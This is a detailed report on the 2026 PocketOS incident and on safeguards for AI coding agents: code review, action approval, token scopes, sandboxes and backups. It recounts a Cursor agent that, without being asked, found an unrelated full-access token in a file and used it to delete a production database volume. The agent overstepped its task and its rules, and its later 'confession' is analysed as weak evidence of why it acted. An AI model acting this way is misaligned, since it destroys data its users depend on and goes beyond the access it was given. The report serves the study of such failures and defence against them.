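# The PocketOS database deletion and human review of AI-written code

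## How AI-written code reaches a live system and where people can check it

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, an AI model that can write code and run commands by itself, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. News coverage in May set the deletion beside two claims about how much code AI now writes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gave the figure for Google, and JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quoted OpenAI's president as saying that AI writes 80% of "your code". The coverage stressed that people still approve such code, but the PocketOS agent deleted the data with a direct command to a cloud provider, and code reviewers normally never see such commands.

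### Model, harness and instructions

A language model on its own only produces text. Someone who programs with a chatbot copies its suggestions into a file and runs the code by hand. A coding agent doesn't need a person to do this, because it combines the model with a harness, which is software that carries out the instructions in the model's output. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are all harnesses. A harness can run a model from a different company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was running Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

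*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts work together in OpenAI's product. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a user who types one sentence may start a long series of actions they never spelled out.

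According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can read and edit files, search the web, use outside services and run any command its user could run from the same terminal.

The maker of the harness writes general instructions for the model, the team that owns the code usually keeps a file of project rules, and the user types the task. According to Bolin, OpenAI's system gives "system" messages the highest priority, followed by "developer" messages, the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies. The model receives all of these as text. A rule against destructive commands makes such a command less likely, but the harness will still run it if the model requests it. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". In a long session, the harness shortens the conversation to a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

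By contrast, if a limit built into the harness blocks a command, the command does not run, whatever the model has written. Codex, for example, confines commands to a sandbox, a closed-off area with restricted access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

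### A small change on its way to production

Suppose a developer at a company like PocketOS asks an agent to make the booking page show return times in the customer's own time zone. The agent searches the project for the relevant files, edits two or three of them and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, edits the code again and reruns the test. All this happens on a working copy of the code, so it doesn't affect what customers see.

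The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can check before it joins the main code. On GitHub, the largest platform for this work, the pull request shows the old and new lines side by side, and automated tests can run again. If the pull request comes from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, these tests wait by default until a person presses a button. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the tests may have access to secrets, so someone should look at the changes before the tests run.

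The next step is code review. A Google book on the company's engineering practice, which predates coding agents, defines it as review of code by someone other than its author, often before the code enters the shared codebase. At Google, a reviewer reads the changes and leaves comments, and the author revises the code. They repeat this until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

Agents make it less clear who counts as a change's author. GitHub treats the developer who asked for the time-zone fix more like an author, even though that developer did not write it. If a repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history) requires approvals, someone other than the person who gave Copilot the task has to approve the change.

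After approval, someone merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the main code. Deployment then puts the merged code on the machines that serve customers. Many companies deploy first to staging, a copy of the system for testing, and then to production, the live system with its real data. As a further check, a company can require a named person or team to approve a deployment before it goes ahead, using a setting described in GitHub's *Deployments and environments*.

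Whether several people review the time-zone fix depends on settings that each team chooses. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that administrators can require a set number of approving reviews and certain passed tests before a merge, or require neither. By default, these rules do not apply to administrators. A required test counts as passed if the system skipped it. An approval can stay valid after somebody adds new code to the pull request, unless the team has turned on the option that cancels old approvals. A company with one or two programmers may have no independent review because nobody else is there to do it.

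An approval doesn't necessarily come from a person. GitHub announced in September, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. A company that has turned it on can truthfully describe a change as reviewed and approved even if no human has read it.

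### A command that goes straight to the provider

Most small companies rent the computers and storage their software runs on from a cloud provider. PocketOS used Railway. A customer can control the rented systems through a dashboard, or a program can control them through an API, an interface that accepts commands from other software. The program shows that it is authorized by sending an API token, which is a long secret string. The token's scope is the set of commands it permits and the resources they can act on.

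A company also rents a volume, the storage unit that holds its database's files. Railway's *Using Volumes* describes a volume as persistent storage that the customer connects to a service, where it appears as an ordinary folder. Its files remain from one deployment to the next, so when the time-zone fix goes live, new code replaces the old code but the bookings stay unchanged.

Deleting a volume through an API takes one short request containing the token, the name of the command and the volume's identifier. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company's API has always worked this way: a program proves its identity and calls a command, and the command runs. Companies' own deployment scripts rely on this every day, and the API handled the agent's request the same way it handles theirs.

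This path skips all the steps of the other one. The agent opens no pull request, so no colleague reviews the changes, and nothing is merged or deployed. An agent could send a request to delete the database in the middle of the time-zone task, as a tool call between two file edits. The developer might later review the edits carefully and find no faults, but the database would already be gone.

A system's code is separate from its data. The code sits in a repository that keeps every earlier version, so a team can go back to last week's code in minutes, but that code doesn't contain any bookings. Commentators have confused the two. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Developer’s AI agent nukes live code and backups* says the agent deleted PocketOS's production code, whereas Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the loss of a database. If the agent had deleted code, a recent copy on any developer's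 laptop would probably have been enough to repair the damage.

Staging keeps experiments away from customers only as long as the credentials used there work nowhere else. If a token covers both staging and production, a command meant for one can run on the other. Abdelwahab concedes that an API may treat the two alike even though a person knows the difference.

Code that goes through review can also destroy data. A pull request may contain an instruction that deletes a database table once the code is live, but a reviewer has a chance to notice it beforehand.

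### Four kinds of safeguard

Engineers have four main ways to prevent or limit such damage. They act at different moments, and only some of them cover both paths.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Code that goes through a pull request | Commands the agent runs directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Before the merge | Covers it | Does not cover them |
| Action approval | Before a single command runs | Covers the agent's steps while it works, but is no check on the finished change | Covers them, if the harness stops to ask |
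| Limits on credentials | When a command reaches the service | Can keep the agent from merging or deploying by itself | Covers them, within the token's scope |
| Means to undo | After the damage | Covers code through its version history, and data through backups | Covers them, if a copy survives |

Action approval means that a person permits a single command before it runs. It is the closest equivalent to code review on the direct path, but it requires a different kind of judgement. A code reviewer can spend an afternoon reading the whole change, whereas someone approving a command sees one line while the agent waits. The request to delete a Railway volume identifies it only by a string of letters and digits, so a careful approver would still have to look up whether the volume belongs to staging or production.

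Settings determine how often the harness asks for approval. OpenAI's Codex can be set to ask before any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when the agent needs to go beyond its sandbox, or never to ask. OpenAI separates these approval policies from the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do. An agent that never asks for approval but has no network access may be safer than one that asks constantly and can reach everything.

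Harness makers also now use other models to approve some commands. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates the company's recommended setting to 29 May 2026, five weeks after the PocketOS deletion. This setting runs commands from a trusted list immediately, runs others in a sandbox where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier, a small model that sorts commands into acceptable and risky. Cursor says the classifier can wrongly allow or block commands. The main versions of Claude Code now start in a similar mode by default. These modes require a person's permission only in a minority of cases, such as when the classifier has blocked a command and the agent persists with it. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on machines separate from the user's computer, never ask for approval.

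Limits on credentials work whether or not anyone is paying attention. If a token covers only the staging system, the provider will refuse to delete a production volume with it, regardless of why the model sent the request or who approved it. Crane argues that a company should be able to restrict a token by operation, environment and resource. These are separate protections, so a token limited to one project may still permit every command within that project.

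An agent may be able to reach more credentials than anyone meant to give it. If a developer saved a token in a file months ago for an unrelated purpose, any agent that can read the file can use that token. The narrow token issued for the task then limits very little. In guidance published the week after the deletion, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partner agencies abroad call for strict control of agents' privileges and for human oversight. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want high-impact actions to keep requiring human approval.

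Undoing the damage is the last resort when other safeguards fail, and it also works differently for files and data. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back with a keystroke. Anthropic calls these restore points "checkpoints". They do not cover databases, APIs or deployments. The harness has no earlier state of these to return to, so any undo has to come from the provider.

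A provider can offer a soft delete, which takes effect only after a waiting period and which the customer can cancel until then. Railway's waiting period is 48 hours. A provider can also keep backups, which are copies of the data from an earlier moment. Railway lets customers schedule daily backups, which it keeps for 6 days, weekly ones, which it keeps for 27 days, and monthly ones, which it keeps for 89 days (*Backups*). Restoring a backup brings back the data as it stood when the provider made the copy, so a company can lose up to a day of bookings with daily backups and up to a month with monthly ones.

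Where backups are stored matters as much as how often the provider makes them. Railway's documentation includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", so these backups protect against a bad edit to the data but not against the loss of the volume itself. By contrast, Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies kept in a separate vault, from which a customer can rebuild a volume after losing or deleting it. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters such as the failure of a data centre, according to Abdelwahab, but customers cannot restore from those themselves and have to wait for Railway's staff. A longer wait does more harm to a rental firm with customers standing at the counter.

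## First-hand accounts of the PocketOS deletion

Most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from Crane and Railway, and each had a reason to blame the other. Crane published his account on X on Saturday 25 April 2026, the day after the agent deleted the database. Railway answered the following Tuesday with the blog post by Abdelwahab, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave a statement to the press. The two sides agree on the main facts. Abdelwahab reprints the command that Crane published and confirms that an agent sent it, using a token it had found on the customer's machine.

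### From Friday afternoon to Sunday evening

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment on a task that Crane calls routine but doesn't specify. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details didn't fit the system it was trying to reach. The agent then set out to delete a Railway volume, though Crane says nobody had asked it to delete anything. A developer would normally have looked for the right credential or asked a colleague.

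The agent needed a token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it also permitted every other command in Railway's API. The agent sent a single volumeDelete command, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the call took nine seconds. The last chance for someone watching to intervene was during the agent's search for a token, and Crane does not say how long that took.

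Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Cooper and Abdelwahab publicly on X. Cooper replied, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." (Evals are automated tests of how an AI system behaves.) PocketOS put a notice on its website about a "major outage caused by an infrastructure incident", and a commenter copied the notice to the programmers' forum Hacker News. According to Crane, Railway could not tell him for more than a day whether it could recover the data.

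The newest backup Crane could access was three months old. PocketOS restored it, so the rental firms could use the software again, but every booking made since then was missing, as were the accounts of firms that had signed up since then. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing the firms whose accounts were missing, and Crane expected that problem alone to take weeks to fix. He had also contacted lawyers. He doesn't say how many firms or bookings the deletion affected, or what it cost.

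Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane told ABC News that Cooper "stepped in fast" once he found out and had the data back within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Cooper gave the same figure, counting from when he and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's announcement on X dated 27 April, which fits a message sent late on Sunday in the United States and read in a time zone further east. PocketOS therefore waited about two days for a 30-minute repair. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Crane hasn't disputed that. Neither Abdelwahab nor Crane explains how PocketOS combined the recovered database with the records it had rebuilt by hand over the weekend.

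The figure of 30 hours in much of the coverage is the time between the deletion and Crane's account of it. He wrote that "30+ hours" had passed and that he still had no answer from Railway. By then the rental firms were already working with the old data, and the missing data had not yet been recovered, so the figure is not the length of the outage or of the recovery.

### Errors in later reports

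Several outlets took the 30 hours for the length of the outage or the time needed to restore the business. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to a "30-hour outage". ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the business took 30 hours to restore. It also dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was April 24, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page. Leib dates the recovery to the day after the incident, but it came two days after.

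Other reports confuse the companies involved. Anysphere made Cursor, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway supplied the hosting. Leib, however, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says Anthropic operates it. The agent found a Railway token, but Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an "AWS key", a credential for Amazon's cloud, which was not involved.

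The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* contains a subtler mistake. It says the token worked through Railway's API for AI agents, but the agent sent its request to the general API that any customer's program can use. Railway does have a separate service for agents, which it promoted on X the day before the deletion. Crane criticizes that service at length for relying on the same permissions.

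Treating the data as permanently lost is the error that most distorts a reader's sense of the harm. On 7 May, BizTech (2026) quoted Bill McDermott, chief executive of the business software company ServiceNow, as saying that PocketOS's databases, reservations and backups were "all gone in nine seconds". Railway had restored them eleven days earlier.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane blames Railway for the token. He says the page where customers create tokens did not warn him that one made for web addresses could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. In his statement to ABC News, Cooper instead described a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions.

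Abdelwahab takes a position between the two. He points out that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one environment within one project, so Crane is wrong that every token gave full access. But he concedes that the page didn't make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. That supports Crane's claim that he did not know what he had, though PocketOS was still responsible for leaving the token in a file the agent could read. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* adds that the token had no expiry date. If PocketOS had created a short-lived token whenever it needed one, the agent would have had to ask a person for it, and that person might have asked why the agent needed it.

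Their accounts of the backups are harder to reconcile. Crane wrote that the backups on Railway had been deleted with the volume, and he had good reason to think so, because Railway's documentation warned that this would happen. Railway's staff had also been telling customers that such deletions were final. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

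Abdelwahab, however, writes that the agent's request only made the backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. The recovery proves that some copy survived, but Railway hasn't said which. Cooper mentions customers' own backups as well as the offsite copies Railway keeps for disasters. If Crane's own backups were intact, the documentation was wrong and he lost two days because the screen was misleading. If Railway had to use the offsite copy, Crane was right that his backups were gone, and his data was restored from a copy he couldn't access himself.

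Railway's own statements about the API are inconsistent. Cooper first said that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. Four days later Abdelwahab explained that the API had done what it always did, and the reply to the other customer supports his account. Cooper then told ABC News that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point to the API that lacked the delay built into newer ones. The API behaved as Railway had built and documented it, but Railway evidently concluded that the design was poor, because it extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions that same week.

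Crane wanted more than a delay, arguing that a destructive command should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. The O'Reilly article, otherwise sympathetic to him, objects that cloud APIs exist so that programs can work without people, and that a customer who wants a person to confirm has to build that step. A commenter on Hacker News added that the agent would have answered yes to an "Are you sure?" prompt from the API. This is a good objection to the typed "DELETE" that Crane also mentions, but not to a message sent to somebody's phone. Another commenter's objection does apply to phone confirmation. If every deletion needs a person, a company can no longer automate the removal of anything, including the temporary systems that its own scripts create and discard all day. A delay still allows automated deletion and gives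 the owner time to notice a mistake, but only if the owner looks within 48 hours.

Crane's tone towards Railway changed quickly. On Saturday he was "appalled", told other customers to reconsider using the company and complained that Cooper had not responded publicly, although the same post quotes Cooper's public reply. On Sunday, after the data was restored, he wrote that he had "always LOVED" the service and proposed that they improve it together.

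Cursor, whose software carried out the agent's request, and Anthropic, whose model produced that request, appear to have made no public statement about the case. Tom's Hardware said it had seen none from either company. ABC News asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet reported an answer.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and he published the reply as a written confession. The agent began by quoting a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and wrote that it had guessed. It also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands that the user hasn't requested (git tracks versions of code). It then listed its failings, including acting without being asked and not reading Railway's documentation. Crane treats the reply as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

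The reply is good evidence of the rules the model had received. Crane says the quotations match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. He later opened the rules file on camera for ServiceNow, and ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* reports that it contained both the instruction about guessing and a ban on destructive commands that the user had not requested. It is less certain how squarely the rules covered this case. The ban, as the agent quoted it, concerns git commands such as overwriting a shared code history, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The agent applied the ban to the deletion anyway, arguing that deleting a volume is far worse. Most people would read the rule that way too, but Crane's claim that the agent admitted to breaking every safety rule it had been given relies on that reading.

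The reply is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in front of it, and a question like Crane's, asked right after a disaster, invites an apology. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database* points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. The agent's most important claim is that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, since it was working in staging, but nothing else supports it, and the model could have written the same sentence whatever had led to the command. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of the details for this reason. Railway confirmed the command, the token and the loss of the database, so those facts don't depend on the agent's reply.

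Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether an agent's explanation of its own actions has any value. One said that asking an agent "why did you do that" rests on a misunderstanding, because the agent only produces text and doesn't decide on something before doing it. Others replied that current models write out their reasoning before they act, and that this text remains available to them for the rest of the session. Another said, without giving data, that a model's explanations agree with outside analysis more often than they would by chance. One commenter proposed testing this by running the agent in a fake environment until it does something destructive, changing whatever it gives as the cause, and checking whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Nobody seems to have published such a test for this case.

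The reliability of the model's account also depends on when and where Crane asked for it. In the session that had deleted the volume, the model would probably still have had access to its commands and their results, and could have reported them correctly. In a new session, it would have had little to go on beyond Crane's description. Sean Regan of ServiceNow asked Crane about this, but the company's article refers readers to a video for the answer.

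### The critics and Crane's replies

Many programmers thought Crane's account left out his own responsibility for the deletion. "I kept reading and reading to find the part where the author took responsibility", one wrote on Hacker News. They objected that PocketOS had kept a powerful production token where an agent could read it and had never checked what the token permitted. Several also suspected that Crane had used a language model to write the post, which they found fitting.

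The critics' best argument is about backups, because it has nothing to do with AI. A common rule is to keep three copies of important data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different location. PocketOS had no recent copy outside Railway. A technical fault or an employee's mistake could have caused the same loss, and one of Crane's harshest critics accepted that a person could easily have deleted the wrong volume. If Crane had practiced restoring the database onto a fresh volume even once, he would have found that his only independent copy was three months old, even if Railway had "buried" its warning about backups in the documentation, as he complains.

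Railway's customers were also divided. A user named sungkhum asked on the company's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, whether it planned to fix the weaknesses that had made things worse for PocketOS. One customer replied that anybody who didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. Another added a second kind of backup immediately after reading Crane's post.

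Some people defended Crane. One commenter pointed out that Cursor had promised protection against destructive commands, and that a paying customer could expect it to keep that promise. Crane quotes the promise himself. Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production, and its best-practice advice stressed human approval for privileged operations. The O'Reilly article spreads the blame more widely and describes AI as an amplifier of existing weaknesses. It argues that a person making the same mistakes would have made them more slowly and might have noticed them halfway through.

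Someone posting as the founder under the name jeremyccrane replied to some of the criticism on Hacker News. The reply said that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, believed its API keys were protected and trusted a widely used provider's backups, and that the post was a warning to others. Crane told ABC News much the same: "I thought we were protected." He remained "extremely bullish" on AI and planned to keep using it every day. These answers are a fairly good defense against the charge of recklessness, but a weaker one against the charge that he hadn't checked, since in each case he describes something he believed or trusted.

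ServiceNow's article sides with Crane in blaming the systems around the model, and says the model itself "didn't fail". ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and recommends it in the same article. Its reporting on what Crane showed on screen is still useful because hardly anyone else asked to see it.

### What remains open

It is unclear whether staging and production shared a volume. The agent's reply says it had not checked if the volume's identifier was "shared across environments", and some commenters concluded that PocketOS ran both on the same storage. ServiceNow likewise reports that the two were not separated at the infrastructure level. Crane's post doesn't describe the arrangement. If they did share a volume, a token limited to staging might have been enough to delete the production data, so the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab recommends might not have protected it.

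A bigger gap is that none of the written accounts establishes whether Cursor prompted anyone for approval before it ran the command. Crane's complaint that there was "No confirmation step" refers to Railway's API. He quotes Cursor's advertising about human approval, but he doesn't say how PocketOS had set up Cursor.

ServiceNow's article, whose author went through the session log with Crane, comes closest to answering whether anyone approved the command. It says the agent "didn't ask for any permission". This could mean that Cursor ran the command without stopping, or only that the model didn't ask in its messages, in which case Cursor itself may still have displayed a request that someone approved.

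It is unclear whether anyone was watching when the agent deleted the database. McDermott told the story as an example of what an agent can do "when no one's watching". But his company, ServiceNow, says in the announcement of its interviews, *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, that Crane "watched" the deletion. The article on the session log says that agents work much faster than Crane could review them, which would be consistent with Crane being present but unable to keep up.

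In a reply on X, which a commenter copied to Hacker News, Crane wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and had been in Cursor's plan mode. He says Cursor markets that mode as limiting an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. If the agent was still under that limit when it deleted the volume, the limit failed, and Cursor bears more responsibility than Crane's original post suggested. If Crane had already approved a plan, then a person had authorized some action, though the plan may not have mentioned a deletion. In the original post, Crane complains about an earlier plan mode fault that affected another user, but he doesn't mention that his own session was using the mode. One commenter thought he must be exaggerating, while others said they had seen agents from several companies edit files when they were supposed to only be planning. The session log that Crane showed on camera,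 together with his Cursor settings from that Friday, would probably show whether the limit was still in force.

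## Product documents: the safeguards at Cursor and Railway

Crane has not published the Cursor settings he was using that Friday, but Cursor's documentation narrows down what they could have been. With that spring's standard settings, Cursor should have stopped and asked someone about the deletion command before running it.

### How Cursor handled commands in spring 2026

Cursor's documentation page *Terminal*, copied on 10 May 2026, about two weeks after the deletion, describes three modes for running commands. In "Ask Every Time", the user had to approve each command. In "Run Everything", the agent ran every command without asking. The default, "Run in Sandbox", ran commands automatically in a restricted area where possible. Approving every command is tiring. In *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, a thread on Cursor's forum from that spring, a user with this problem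 was advised to switch to the sandbox.

A sandboxed command could read files across the computer, but it could write only to the project and temporary folders and contact only internet addresses on a list. Cursor's standard list consisted mostly of sites that supply programming tools and code libraries, and Railway was not on it. The sandbox would therefore have let the PocketOS agent search the disk for a token but blocked the deletion request. Cursor would then have asked the user whether to skip the command, run it outside the sandbox, or run it and approve it automatically in future.

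The request did reach Railway, and there are several possible explanations. PocketOS may have been using Run Everything, or may have opened the sandbox to the whole internet. Someone may have approved the command when Cursor displayed an approval prompt. The sandbox may have failed. Or PocketOS may have put curl, the program the agent used to send the request, on its allowlist of commands that run immediately and outside the sandbox.

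A developer could easily make the mistake of allowing curl so that the agent can download documentation, without considering that curl can also send a cloud provider a request to delete a volume. In its forum announcement *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor wrote that broad allowlists gave agents more freedom than users wanted. One of its examples was "find", which searches for files but can also delete them. Cursor built the sandbox as an alternative to ever more detailed lists.

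Another setting kept the agent from deleting files without approval, but it applied only to files on the user's own computer, so it would not have prevented the deletion of a volume at Railway.

Crane later said he had been using plan mode, which should have limited the agent to reading until he approved a plan. The software vendor MintMCP describes two separate faults in plan mode. One was the December 2025 bug that Crane mentions, in which Cursor failed to enforce the restriction. The other was a known problem in which plan mode switched to the ordinary agent mode by itself. Either could explain a deletion during a planning session, though nobody has shown that either occurred at PocketOS.

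A read-only mode is difficult to enforce on an agent that can use a terminal. The harness can remove the tool for editing files, but a terminal command may read or write, and the harness has to determine which. With curl, the difference between fetching a list of volumes and deleting one is a few words in the request. Cursor's "ask" mode is also meant to be read-only, yet in *Agent Ran Database Command in Ask Mode* a user describes an agent that changed a database's structure and contents while in that mode.

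### Why a written rule is only advice

PocketOS also relied on written rules, which reach the model only as part of its prompt. Training makes models likely to follow such rules, but no other part of the system checks the model's commands against them before running them.

Even rare failures add up when an agent runs many commands. If a model broke a rule once in 10,000 commands, a company whose agents ran 1,000 a day would see a violation about every ten days. A Cursor user reports such a violation in *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*.

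A rule also depends on the model having its facts right. According to its later explanation, the PocketOS agent treated the volume as a disposable part of staging. If that is accurate, a rule such as "never delete production data" might not have helped, because the model had not identified the data as production data. A provider's check of the token before any deletion doesn't depend on whether the model is right.

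### Railway's four levels of access

Railway did check the token, but the token permitted the deletion. Railway's *Public API* describes four ways to give a program access:

- An account token reaches everything the customer can reach, in every workspace they belong to. A workspace is a shared area that holds a team's projects.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace.
- A project token reaches one environment, such as staging, within one project.
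- With OAuth, the method behind many "log in with" buttons, an outside app asks for access and the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share.

The agent found an account token. Customers create this kind of token by choosing "No workspace" from a menu, and they could easily think that option gives less access when it actually gives more.

It isn't clear that any of the narrower tokens would have both suited Crane's purpose and protected his data. If the web addresses he managed belonged to live services, he needed access to production, and a project token for production appears to allow volume deletions there too. A token that could only change web addresses would have protected his data, but Railway's API tokens all permit the same commands and differ only in where they work.

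### Two ways to delete a volume

Railway had recognized the danger of accidental deletion more than a year before the PocketOS case. In March 2025, Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) announced a waiting period for deleted projects. In August, *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced a 48-hour waiting period for deleted volumes and listed choosing the wrong environment as one way people lose data. But for about eight months, this delay did not cover volumes deleted with the API command volumeDelete.

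In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains how Railway built the delay. The post is undated, but he wrote it when the delay for volumes was new. A customer who deletes a volume in the dashboard first creates a "patch", a batch of proposed changes to review before applying. When the customer applies it, Railway's server checks that they have access to the environment. For a destructive change, they must also be an administrator and, if they have set up two-factor authentication, enter a one-time code.

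The server then marks the volume to be deleted in 48 hours and emails the project's administrators. If someone cancels the deletion, the server removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, it sends the machine that stores the volume a command to destroy it, then updates Railway's records.

In the published code, this process starts only if the request specifies a delay and includes both the user's identity and the patch's identifier. Otherwise, the code deletes the volume immediately. A direct command like the agent's doesn't belong to a patch, so it could not have met these conditions. Railway hasn't published the code behind volumeDelete, which may never have reached this check, but the customer would have lost the volume immediately either way. A safer design would delay every deletion unless the caller explicitly requested an immediate one.

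The "legacy endpoint" Cooper described was a single old command in Railway's API, not a forgotten address that Railway had left running, as the phrase may suggest. According to Railway, its dashboard and customers' own programs both use this API.

The same documents suggest an answer to the open question of whether staging and production shared a volume. On Railway, one volume can exist in several environments. Each environment has its own "volume instance", but all the instances share the volume's identifier. The agent's command gave a volume identifier but no environment. Railway's published code for the final deletion deletes every matching instance. If volumeDelete worked the same way, a command the agent meant for staging could have deleted production's data too, even if the two environments held separate data. That would fit the agent's statement that it had not checked whether the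 identifier was shared, but neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed this explanation.

### Why the backups disappeared too

Railway's ordinary backups are snapshots. Each one is small and cheap because it stores only the data that has changed, relying on the volume or on other snapshots for the rest. In the last step of a deletion, the storage machine runs a "recursive" destroy command, which removes the volume and everything that belongs to it, including its snapshots.

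Abdelwahab calls the loss of PocketOS's backups a "cascading delete", in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it. He doesn't say whether the storage machine had also run its destroy command, which would show whether the snapshots themselves survived.

Railway makes the disaster copies whether or not a customer has set up backups, but customers can't count on getting them. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had accidentally replaced a volume on 7 May asked whether Railway had any snapshots of its own. The reply covered only the backups customers set up themselves and the 48-hour grace period, which doesn't apply to a volume that someone has wiped rather than deleted. Less than two weeks earlier, Railway had recovered PocketOS's data after a public outcry and its chief executive's direct involvement.

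### Which safeguards would have helped

| Safeguard | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | None | The agent opened no pull request |
| Action approval | Could have prevented it | Cursor stops to ask, and the person reads the command |
| Narrower token | Might have prevented it | The token excludes production or excludes deletion |
| No token on disk | Would probably have prevented it | The agent can reach no other powerful credential |
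| Separate credentials for staging | Might have prevented it | The agent can reach only the staging credentials |
| Typed confirmation | Probably none | The agent does not type the confirmation itself |
| Confirmation on a separate device | Could have prevented it | The agent cannot use the device, and the person understands the request |
| Soft delete | Would have made it reversible | Someone notices within 48 hours |
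| Independent backups | Would have made most of the loss reversible | The copies are recent and beyond the token's reach |

Code review could have mattered only indirectly. If the file with the token was in PocketOS's repository, a reviewer might have noticed the token when someone added it. Crane doesn't say whether the file was there, only that it was unrelated to the agent's task.

**Action approval** had a better chance of preventing the mistake here than it often does, because the command was fairly easy to read. It contained the word "volumeDelete", and nobody had asked for a deletion, so a person reading it could have refused without knowing which volume the identifier stood for. The decision is harder for someone who expects a deletion. The customer who wrote to Railway about a lost volume on 13 April had two volumes attached to one database and deleted the wrong one. People also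 read less carefully after many prompts, which Cursor's engineers cite as a reason for asking less often.

A **narrower token** might have prevented the deletion, depending on its scope. A workspace token would not have prevented it if PocketOS kept staging and production in the same workspace. A project token for staging probably would have, although Railway doesn't document how such a token treats a command that names a volume but no environment. A project token for production would have allowed the deletion.

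Keeping **no token on disk** would have prevented the agent from getting access the way it did, but it may have had another way. Crane had created the token for Railway's command-line program. Railway explains in its guidance for agents that logging in to this program stores a session on the user's computer. An agent that can run the program can use that session, so deleting one token file doesn't necessarily remove the agent's access.

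**Separate credentials for staging** have the same weakness. The agent seems to have had a credential for its staging task, since the trouble began when that credential didn't match. The separation failed because the agent could also access a more powerful credential. A company gets the full benefit only if it runs the agent on a machine, or in a container (a closed-off environment for a program), that holds no credentials except those for staging.

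A **typed confirmation** is weak because, as the commenter on Hacker News pointed out, the agent could answer it. Railway also documents a "--yes" option that skips the confirmation in its command-line program's volume deletion command, because scripts need to run without a person. Requiring the volume's name would be only slightly better, since the agent could look it up with the same token. The lookup might reveal that the volume belonged to production, and the model might then stop, but the safeguard would again rely on the model's judgement.

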